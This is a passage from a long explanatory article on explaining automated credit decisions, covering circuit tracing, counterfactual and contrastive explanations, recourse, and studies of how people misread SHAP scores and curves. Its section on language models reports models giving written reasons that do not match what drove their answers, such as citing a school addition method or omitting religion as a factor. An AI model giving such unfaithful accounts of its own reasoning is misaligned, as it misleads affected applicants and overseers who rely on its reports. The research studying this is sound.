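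The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement doesn't match the original perfectly, and it doesn't explain the attention layers, a major part of the network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since traced computations directly on a model's own neurons. They found that the neurons form as sparse a set of building blocks as the specially trained components of sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool, which suggests that researchers may not always need a replacement. But Barez and colleagues say the computations that such methods recover may be incomplete and hard to validate.

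An end user couldn't use any of this directly. She would need access to the network's internal activity, which companies often don't give to outsiders, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even their viewing tool takes some time to learn. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a graph of Ana's application wouldn't show how the model treats other applications. An auditor with access could investigate for her and explain the findings in plain words, but three times out of four the auditor might learn little.

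### When a language model writes its own reasons

A lender that makes decisions with a language model can get an explanation much more easily by asking the model. The same study shows why that explanation may not describe what the model did. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data.

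The same thing can happen with loans. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications in pairs meant to differ in only one respect. They looked for factors that moved decisions more in one direction than the other but were cited as reasons in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. These factors shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Five of the models favoured women, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one answer and as acceptable in the other.

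Another language model wrote the paired applications, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended respect. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for this kind of reason, but it won't have caught everything. The researchers also counted a factor as stated when a model mentioned it only to dismiss it, as Grok 4.1 Fast did when it called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This probably makes the results too low, because it would miss a model that denied using a factor and used it anyway.

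*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in probabilities. One model had no independent information about a person's honesty and put the probability at 0.5, while another had no track record for a different person and chose 0.9. Comparing two different models proves little, but across the study the same justification accompanied values from 0.5 to 1.0, so it can't explain why a model chose a particular value.

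*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used financial data, including loans, to compare language models' descriptions of each feature's effect with the pattern in the models' SHAP values. The two agreed only a little more than half the time. It is hard to know how much of the disagreement is due to the models, because the comparison treats the correlation between a feature's values and its SHAP scores as the right answer. That correlation works poorly for a feature like the number of accounts, where both too few and too many count against an applicant.

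A fairer test checks a model's explanation against the model's own behaviour. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten older open models classified a text, edited it slightly to try to change their own answer, and then classified the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Having a model first name the key evidence for its answer made its explanations more convincing, because its edits looked more like what human annotators would have chosen. But those edits changed the answer less often, so the explanations were less accurate.

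The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Other language models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the written explanation. The measure is

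gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it supplies 6 of the 20 missing points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. The model's own explanations therefore seem to contain something that an outside observer can't easily guess.

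In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it should not take active measures. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes. Newer models may do better, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among commercial models.

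These results are compatible with the less favorable ones, because people can predict what a model will do without knowing how it does it. The school method of addition would help anyone predict Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to other sums, even though the model didn't use that method. If a language model had rejected Ana's application, its written reasons would give her some idea of how it would treat a similar one, but she couldn't rely on them to list everything that counted against her.

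## What counterfactual and contrastive explanations answer, and what they do not

A lender can tell a refused applicant what would have got her the loan without explaining how its program works. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving people this kind of explanation for automated decisions. In the paper's example, a refused applicant is told that his income was £30,000 and that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the values some features had and other values that would have led the model to a different result, with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible.

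### Finding the nearest approved file

Training a model means adjusting the model until it fits the data. To find a counterfactual, a program leaves the model alone and adjusts one person's data. It looks for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real file, f is the model's output, y′ is the output she wants, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The program keeps raising the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest

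d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot in that feature. In Ana's original reference group, the MAD is €500 for income and 0.5 for the number of accounts, so a €1,000 change in income and a change of one account each add 2 to the distance.

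| Change to Ana's file | Points | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four accounts | 50 | Refused | 2 |
| Three accounts | 60 | Approved | 4 |
| Income of €4,500 | 55 | Approved | 3 |
| Four accounts and income of €3,500 | 55 | Approved | 3 |

Ben would also get 60 points with three accounts, but only 50 with two. So Ana has to close two accounts and Ben has to open two. They can learn this from these explanations, but not from their SHAP scores, which were identical.

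The table also shows that there may be more than one "nearest approved file". Two of Ana's options are equally near, and the simplest option, having three accounts, is further away. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing methods produce a kind of sufficient reason. Having three accounts would be sufficient for Ana at her present income, but it isn't necessary. She could earn more instead, though she may not realise that if she hears only about accounts.

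### What counts as near

A program that treats the number of accounts as continuous could also recommend that Ana hold three and a half of them, which would give her exactly 55 points. Wachter and colleagues had this problem with a neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but when they measured the changes by plain squared distance, the program returned values for race such as 0.3 and −1.0.

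When they allowed only 0 and 1, the distance measure caused another problem. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and the program suggested raising them to 8.4 and 20.6. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so the impossible average of 8.4 counted as a small change. With the same network and the MAD distance, the student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

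Ana can also get a different answer when the lender's rule stays the same. The next table shows each change as an amount of income, which depends on how much income one account counts for.

| Change to Ana's file | One account counts as €250 | As €1,000 | As €2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accounts | **500** | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Income of €4,500 | 1,500 | **1,500** | **1,500** |
| Four accounts and income of €3,500 | 750 | **1,500** | 2,500 |

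All three options are correct under every measure. The measure affects only which option is nearest (in bold), and this matters if the lender mentions only one.

Searching for small changes also doesn't guarantee a realistic file. Researchers use nearly the same calculation to make adversarial examples, which are images with changes that people barely notice but that make a classifier get them wrong. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered case is possible matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

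### Offering several options

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that looks for k counterfactuals together. It minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The cᵢ are the altered files. The yloss term penalises files that don't get the desired result y, and dist penalises those far from the original. Wachter and colleagues' formula penalises any gap between the output and the target, so with a target of 55 points it would penalise the 60 points Ana gets with three accounts. DiCE's penalty disappears once the output is safely past the threshold.

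The last term rewards variety. K is a table with the entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals, this works out as

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + dist(c₁, c₂))²

The variety score for two files ranges from 0 if they are identical to nearly 1 if they are very different. For Ana, the pair "three accounts" and "an income of €4,500" scores 0.95. Replacing "three accounts" with the mixed option lowers the score to 0.89. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much extra distance is acceptable in exchange for more variety.

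Users can also restrict the search. If Ana says that her income can't rise, DiCE can keep it fixed. Ruling out impossible changes makes the advice more practical, but it can also hide evidence of what a prediction depended on. In the law school example, according to one counterfactual, a Black student would need an exam score of 33.5 and would need to be white. This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on her race. A program that never alters race would not produce that evidence. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

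Mothilal and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are always true of the model because they give its actual output, but this holds only for examples that reach the desired result, and the search can fail to find them. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that on average at least 96% of DiCE's examples were valid on three datasets, but on hospital triage data the figure was as low as 68% in one setting. A lender should run every suggestion through its model before sending it. DiCE remains a common starting point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on its definition to add expert knowledge.

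### The difference from a contrastive explanation

A contrastive explanation cites the difference between what happened (the fact) and the alternative it is compared with (the foil), and a counterfactual gives a change that would reach the foil. If Ana asks why the lender refused her but not Dan, the contrastive answer is that she earns €2,000 less than he does. The counterfactual answer is that earning €1,500 more would have been enough for approval. This answer requires only the lender's rule and a desired result, not a comparison with Dan.

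Researchers don't use the terms "counterfactual" and "contrastive" consistently. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes contrastive explanations as similar cases with a different outcome, which most other researchers would call counterfactuals. It is therefore safer to classify an explanation by its content than by its label.

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a contrastive method based on how doctors diagnose. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and a doctor decides on flu partly because the patient has no sputum or chills. The symptoms that support the diagnosis are pertinent positives, and the absent ones that would have changed it are pertinent negatives. For an image that a network classifies as a 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that would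 be enough on its own for the network to classify it as a 3. The pertinent negative is a small line missing from the top of the image that, if added, would change the classification to a 5.

To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c × loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The loss is high while the classification stays the same. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an example and then reconstructs it. If it was trained on realistic examples, it reconstructs unrealistic ones badly, so the last term penalizes them. For a pertinent positive, δ is instead a part of the input, and the loss is high unless that part gets the same classification by itself.

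Suppose we apply this method to loans and treat zero as "absent". Carla's pertinent positive is all three of her accounts and €2,500 of her income, which together earn exactly 55 points. Ana's pertinent negative is another €1,500 of income. The method can't find her other simple option, closing accounts, because a pertinent negative only adds things. For Ben, it could find both the extra income and the two extra accounts. The method suits features such as symptoms and pen strokes better than features where having less may help.

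*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. If so, the pertinent positive distinguishes Dhurandhar and colleagues' method from counterfactual explanations, because it shows what was enough for the result instead of what would have changed it.

### Explaining the decision instead of the score

Importance scores usually divide up a model's numerical output, but Ana wants to know about a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example in which the most important feature for the output has no effect on the decision. Three features are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and all three are present. The model computes

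x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ = 22

and the system says yes if the result is at least 1. Measured against a case with no features present, the SHAP scores are 6, 6 and 10, so x₃ seems most important. But without x₃ the result is 2, and the answer is still yes. The feature x₃ matters only when x₁ or x₂ is present, and then the result is already high enough.

One could calculate SHAP scores for the decision itself, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The scores are then ½, ½ and 0, so x₃ correctly gets no credit. However, Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that two other rules produce the same scores.

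| The system says yes if this is at least 1 | SHAP scores for the decision | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃ | ½, ½, 0 | Removing x₁ and x₂ together |
| x₁x₂ | ½, ½, 0 | Removing either x₁ or x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | ½, ½, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

Under the last rule, x₃ scores 0 although removing it would change the decision. Its effects cancel out in the average over orders.

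An alternative to importance scores is to list sets of features. A set explains a decision if replacing its values with preset ones changes the decision, and no smaller set within it would do so. A test on Lending Club data used a simulated system that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. The loan amount had the largest SHAP score for all four refused applicants examined, but one of them had six explanatory sets, another had fifteen, and they shared only one.

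For the applicant with fifteen sets, either an average loan amount or an average income would have been enough for approval. With a risk limit 2.5 percentage points lower, she would have needed both. The SHAP scores, calculated for those two features alone, were ½ each under either limit.

This is a convincing argument against using importance scores to explain decisions, and the paper itself notes that nobody designed the scores for that. But explanations based on sets of features also depend on the choice of reference values. If the preset values are the averages in Ana's group, changing her income to €4,000 leaves her at 50 points, while changing her number of accounts to three brings her to 60. The only explanation is then "accounts", and Ana never learns that a higher income could also help. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar effect for the applicant with six sets. Her loan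 was $16,122 larger than average but only $123 larger than expected for similar applicants whom the system approved. When they used the expected values, the loan amount no longer appeared and income became the only explanation.

### From a changed entry to an action

Even a correct counterfactual describes a file, and Ana has to do something in the world to get that file. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list four assumptions that such advice relies on:

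- A change in a feature corresponds to an action. Someone told to increase his income might take a better-paid job, but that would reset his length of employment, and the lender might refuse him again because of it.
- The spread of values in the training data makes features comparable. One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, and neither figure need reflect what the changes would cost the applicant.
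- The decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Somebody who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to please a lender.
- The model is stable and monotonic, and has only two possible results. Monotonic means that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes things worse.

The last assumption fails under the lender's rule, because if Ana closes three accounts instead of two, she is back at 50 points. People often can't control a feature exactly, so they may overshoot. The model that Cheon and colleagues trained on lending data rewarded a lower income for at least one applicant, which Barocas and colleagues thought unrealistic for a credit model.

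Lenders also retrain their models, so the approval cutoff may have moved to 65 by the time Ana has closed her accounts. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. The problem may be worse for newer systems that use in-context learning, which means they predict from example records supplied with each case. Changing those examples can change the prediction even if nobody retrains the model. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) notes that methods like DiCE are meant for fixed, trained models.

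A counterfactual explanation can also leave out a better result when more than two are possible. Suppose the lender charges less interest at 70 points or more. Three accounts would get Ana the expensive loan, and she might accept it without learning that €1,000 more income would have got her the cheaper one. The lender chooses which result to explain, and it may prefer the one that earns it more. Barocas and colleagues see no easy solution. To give Ana advice that fits her life, the lender would have to know much more about her, which threatens her privacy. If it lets her try out changes herself, she may eventually work out the whole model, which the lender may want to keep secret.

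### When one change causes another

Even otherwise sound advice can fail when changing one feature also changes another. Suppose the lender also takes 10 points off anyone whose oldest account is less than two years old. Two of Ana's five accounts are ten years old and the other three are new. The counterfactual "three accounts, all else unchanged" gives her 60 points. She gets that score if she closes two of the new accounts, but only 50 points if she closes the two old ones.

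Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that ignoring such links can also make advice needlessly demanding. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves people if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

She has $200,000 by this formula. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance. To predict the effect of a raise to $85,000, one proceeds as follows:

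1. Find the part of her balance that her salary doesn't explain: $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set her salary to $85,000 and keep that $2,500 fixed.
3. Work out her new balance: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough instead of $25,000. Karimi and colleagues propose searching for actions instead of files:

min over A: cost(A), such that h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

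Here A is a set of interventions, h is the decision, and x_A is the person's file after the interventions and all their downstream effects. They prove that, in general, changing only the features named in a counterfactual produces the file the counterfactual describes only if those features don't affect any others.

The calculation needs an equation for every link between features, and it assumes that no hidden factor affects several of them at once. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one can learn these equations from data under the same assumption, which can be unrealistic. Mothilal and colleagues take a more modest approach and filter out counterfactuals that break known causal constraints, such as one in which a person has a more advanced degree at a younger age.

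Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent. They defended this choice on the grounds that accurate causal models are hard to build and that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their files. If the lender recorded five accounts when Ana had three, correcting that entry wouldn't change the age of any account, so the right test is to edit that field and leave the rest alone. When Ana plans to do something, the lender should account for how her action would change other fields.

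### Why similar people can get opposite advice

Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, discussed earlier, shows that no method can always give useful advice and also give similar people similar advice. The theorem is about lists of numbers, and it also applies to counterfactuals because the difference between the altered file and the real one is such a list. For Ana's option of three accounts, the list is 0 for income and −2 for accounts.

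Suppose a person can change her features by at most a distance δ. An explanation φ(x) is recourse-sensitive if, whenever some reachable file y would be good enough,

φ(x) = α(y − x) for some such y and some α > 0

The explanation φ points towards a file that would get the desired decision, though it need not give the right distance. It is robust if it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in x never causes a sudden jump in φ.

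The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one feature and the model f(x) = x². Say that people want to raise their output by at least 3 and can move x by at most 2.

1. Moving right by 2 raises the output by (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4. This is at least 3 if x is −0.25 or more.
2. By symmetry, moving left works if x is 0.25 or less.
3. Anyone below −0.25 can only succeed by moving left, so φ must be negative there. Anyone above 0.25 needs a positive φ.
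4. A continuous φ must therefore equal 0 somewhere from −0.25 to 0.25. But 0 doesn't point anywhere, and everyone in that range could succeed by moving either way.

Counterfactuals always point to a file the model would approve if one is within reach, so their advice cannot always change continuously with the applicant's file. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two people just either side of the centre get opposite advice.

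Ana and Ben also get opposite advice, but their case is not an example of the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest counterfactual changes gradually if the set of approved files is convex, meaning a straight line between any two approved files stays within the set. The lender's approved files form a convex set if we ignore that accounts come in whole numbers. Carla's file, which the lender approves, is halfway between Ana's and Ben's, so the recommended change can shrink to zero on the way from one to the other.

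A realistic model can easily fail this condition. As we saw, Cheon and colleagues' model would have approved one applicant only if she used less than about 50% of her available credit or between 65.1% and 67.7%. An otherwise identical applicant who used 57% would be told to borrow less, because the nearest approved level is just under 50%, while one who used 58% would be told to borrow more, because the nearest is 65.1%.

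Both applicants would get advice that works, though the difference may look unfair. Fokkema and colleagues say that providing recourse should come first, which seems right because consistent advice is no use to someone it can't help. They are less willing to dismiss the jumps in advice as rare. Only a few people may be exactly on the dividing line, but everyone near it has a close neighbour who gets very different advice. Telling both applicants about both options would remove most of the problem.

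### Ranges and combined methods

A range can also protect people from overshooting. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that give single values with ones that give ranges, and found that participants understood the ranges better. For both Ana and Ben, a correct range would be "two to four accounts and an income of at least €3,500". The same words were misleading earlier as a description of the whole model, but as a counterfactual, the range only has to be right about the people inside it. It still leaves out the option of having three accounts and an income of €3,000 a month.

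VanNostrand and colleagues used a method called FACET, which guarantees approval throughout the range. They note that two other methods they review, LORE and LEWIS, do not offer this guarantee. Without it, Ana could do exactly what the letter recommended and be refused again.

Other researchers have tried to use the short list of scores to show what would change a decision. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (Rathi, 2019) explains "why P, not Q?" by listing the features whose SHAP scores favour P and those whose scores count against Q. The program then replaces the values of the features that count against Q with those of similar cases until the model's prediction changes to Q. In one example, it changes a flower's predicted species by lengthening its petals. One of the eight counterfactuals in that example is identical to the original flower, so it can't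 have changed the prediction. SHAP's scores also limit which features the program changes, and a feature with a score of zero may still be able to change the decision.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use counterfactuals as the reference group for SHAP. They recognise that two people can have similar scores and need opposite changes, so they add a sign for each feature:

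signᵢ = sign of (average of feature i among the counterfactuals − the person's value)

If the only counterfactual is the applicant's own file with three accounts, Ana and Ben both get 0 for income and −20 for accounts. The sign then indicates that Ana should hold fewer accounts and Ben more. This corrects a serious fault of ordinary SHAP scores. On three public datasets, the method was better than existing methods at suggesting changes that overcome a bad result, though by a measure that Albini and colleagues proposed themselves.

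The sign doesn't show how large a change is needed, and it can be 0 when a change in either direction would work. Suppose an applicant uses 57.5% of her credit, like the one in Cheon and colleagues' study, and her counterfactuals are 49% and 66%. They average 57.5%, so the sign is 0, although either change would get her approved. The same zero appears in Fokkema and colleagues' proof.

Albini and colleagues want to spare people a long list of counterfactuals, which is reasonable if there are a hundred. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* also turns counterfactuals into scores, and the scores hardly changed when the researchers varied how diverse DiCE's examples had to be. But even with stable scores, Ana can't tell which changes work alone and which have to go together. Both methods calculate their scores from counterfactuals, so the lender could send Ana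 a few of those instead.

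## What people infer from the explanations they are shown

Suppose the lender sends Ana both kinds of explanation: her scores of −10 for income and −15 for accounts, and a statement that it would approve her with three accounts. Both are correct, but they only help if she draws the right conclusions from them. Researchers who study this measure at least three abilities, and a person can have one without the others:

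- Reading what an explanation shows. Ana should be able to tell from the scores that her accounts counted against her more than her income did.
- Recognising what it does not show. She should notice that the scores don't tell her whether to open accounts or close them.
- Predicting the model. She should be able to work out how the lender would treat a different applicant.

Many studies measure only one of these and call it understanding, so findings that seem to conflict may be about different abilities.

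### Easy to read, easy to over-read

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), tested reading and recognising in the same people. The 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They looked at results from an imaginary health app that sorted people into high or low risk of a disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and a different patient:

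- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a decision surface, which is a map of how one patient's result would change as two features varied
- a counterfactual, such as the blood sugar and body mass index that would have put the patient at low risk
- the model itself, drawn as a decision tree or written as an equation.

The models were simple enough for every explanation to be exactly right, so any mistakes came from the participants. They judged two statements for each explanation, only one of which it could confirm or rule out, and could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement about the bar chart was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart couldn't confirm or rule this out, because its bars showed how much the model relied on each feature, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the risk.

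Participants were right about what the decision surface showed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse when the explanation left a statement open and the right answer was "cannot infer". They chose that answer correctly 39% of the time for counterfactuals and about 20% to 27% of the time for the other three types, as estimated from the study's regression results. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

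Participants had little sense of where they were going wrong. Their confidence averaged 72.4 out of 100 for statements that the explanation settled and 66.7 for statements it did not. For the bar chart, confidence was not significantly lower for the unsettled statements, and people who read too much into the chart were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations that are easiest to understand are also the most misleading. Participants rated the bar chart and the decision surface as the easiest, and recognised their limits less often than those of counterfactuals. But the model itself was hard to read, and participants weren't significantly better at recognising its limits than the bar chart's. Confusion may also explain part of the pattern. Someone who can't make sense of a counterfactual may answer "cannot infer" to both statements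 about it, and be marked wrong on one and right on the other. Each explanation also had its own pair of statements, and some pairs may have been harder than others. The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that being good at reading explanations doesn't protect people from over-reading them, because participants who did well on what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what they left out.

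### How a misreading starts

The bar chart in that study described a whole model. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied explanations of single decisions, the kind Ana would get. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviews were about Alex, an invented customer who wanted a higher credit limit and scored 31 when he needed 50.

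Participants saw Alex's SHAP scores, a counterfactual and a set of curves, one type at a time. Each curve showed how his score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. Ana's curve for accounts would rise from 30 points at no accounts to 60 at three, then fall back to 30 at six. The interviewers asked the same four questions about each type of explanation. The table shows how many of the nine participants worked out an answer from an explanation that didn't contain it.

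| Question | SHAP scores | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | Contained the answer | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature count for or against Alex? | Contained the answer | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower his score? | 4 | 1 | Contained the answer |
| What could he change to reach 50? | 3 | Contained the answer | Contained the answer |

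Four people thought the SHAP scores showed which way to change a feature. One said that three features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". If Ana reasoned this way, she would open a sixth account.

Seven people assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most. Ana could easily make this mistake too. If the lender told her only that it would approve her with an income of €4,500, she might conclude that income was her main problem, even though accounts ranked first in her scores.

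All nine judged importance from the curves, for example by picking the steepest. But how steep a curve looks depends on the scale of its axes. Ana's income curve rises 10 points for every €1,000, and it can look steep or nearly flat depending on how many euros the horizontal axis covers.

The participants generally did well on questions that the explanation answered. For other questions, they relied on a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a software term for a simplified tool that people can't use correctly without knowing the details it hides. Ana's list of scores, for example, doesn't show the reference group.

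Some of these assumptions are true of some models, which makes them harder to give up. All nine participants thought the trends in Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. Under the lender's rule, they would be right about the shape of the curve for accounts, which is the same for everyone, but they would be wrong if the effect of accounts depended on income.

The interviewers always asked for an answer, and a question like "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is one. The interviews therefore show how people reason when pressed for an answer, but not how often they would make these mistakes on their own.

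### Why more explanations did not correct the errors

The researchers then put all three types of explanation on one dashboard, which contained the answer to every question. Participants still often stuck with the explanation they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already thought, which suggests that missing information was not the only cause of their mistakes.

One participant ranked the features by looking at the curves, then saw that the SHAP scores seemed to match and took this as evidence that curves show importance. Another decided from the peak of a curve that Alex's number of loans had helped him, and thought the counterfactual supported this because it didn't mention loans. A third couldn't make sense of the SHAP scores and relied on the curves alone.

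The dashboard failed because these people misunderstood what kind of question each chart could answer, and nothing on the screen corrected them. An extra chart might reveal such a mistake if it gave a clearly different answer, but even then people can dismiss the chart they find confusing. If the answers happen to agree, the misreading seems correct. For example, Ana's scores rank accounts first and the lender's statement mentions only accounts, so she could wrongly conclude that a counterfactual names the most important feature.

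The researchers also tried a chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation. This made the right information easier to find, but participants often kept their misreadings. One participant read about SHAP scores and still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given a correct answer without explaining what was wrong with the participant's earlier interpretation.

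### Telling people what an explanation leaves out

Research on misconceptions suggests that a correction works better when it identifies the mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. Xuan and colleagues redesigned their chatbot to do this. If someone looking at a curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve can't show this because it varies one feature and holds the others fixed. It then shows the SHAP scores and explains why they answer the question.

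In an online test of the new chatbot, half of the 316 participants saw SHAP scores and half saw curves. Within each half, one group got the explanation with a short note on what it showed. Another group could also question a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits when a question went beyond them. The last group used the full chatbot, which added a second explanation that fitted the question. People in the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

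Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the right choice was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also adds a fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores: answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
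| SHAP scores: unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves: unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The 158 people who saw SHAP scores were split into groups of 54, 53 and 51. Those without a chatbot recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions. Random guessing would score about 28%, since the sample questions in the paper offer three or four choices each. The chatbot groups did better, and not simply because they chose "cannot tell" more often. That would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, but those scores rose too.

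Some of the rise from 28.7% to 49.7% may have come from the instructions. These gave both chatbot groups the goal of finding out what the explanation could and couldn't tell them, and suggested practice questions similar to those in the test. The group without a chatbot had no such practice and finished in about 10 minutes, compared with about 16 for the chatbot groups. The further rise to 65.7% is harder to explain this way, since both chatbot groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people understand the limits of one explanation better when they can contrast it with another that does answer their question.

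Even with the full version, people failed to recognise about a third of the unanswerable questions. The test came straight after the practice, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts. The chatbot also made mistakes, and chose a suitable explanation for only 83 of 100 sampled questions.

People who learned from the chatbot only what the SHAP scores couldn't show rated the scores as less detailed than people who had no chatbot. Those who also got a second explanation rated the scores more highly than those who learned only the limits. A lender that wants satisfied customers might therefore prefer not to mention the limits unless it can also answer the question the scores leave open.

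A letter to Ana could say in a few lines that her scores compare her with four other applicants, that they don't show whether she should open or close accounts, and that she would be approved with three accounts. Nobody in the study read a letter like this; participants were told about a limit when they asked a question that went beyond it. According to the 2025 study, a general list of limits would probably not be enough, because every explanation leaves out too much to list.

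The chatbot's logs give some idea of which limits to mention. Of the questions people typed, 77.5% went beyond the explanation they were shown. For SHAP scores, these questions were most often about what the applicant could change. This is weak evidence of what real applicants would ask, because the survey suggested questions and a language model sorted them, but it matches what Ana wants to know.

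### Does one type work better than another?

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared explanation types directly. They recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got SHAP scores, and two got counterfactuals showing what would lower the model's estimate by €50,000. These gave either a single value for each feature or a range. The experiment had three rounds:

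1. Participants saw 20 houses with the model's estimates and any explanations, and guessed the true prices.
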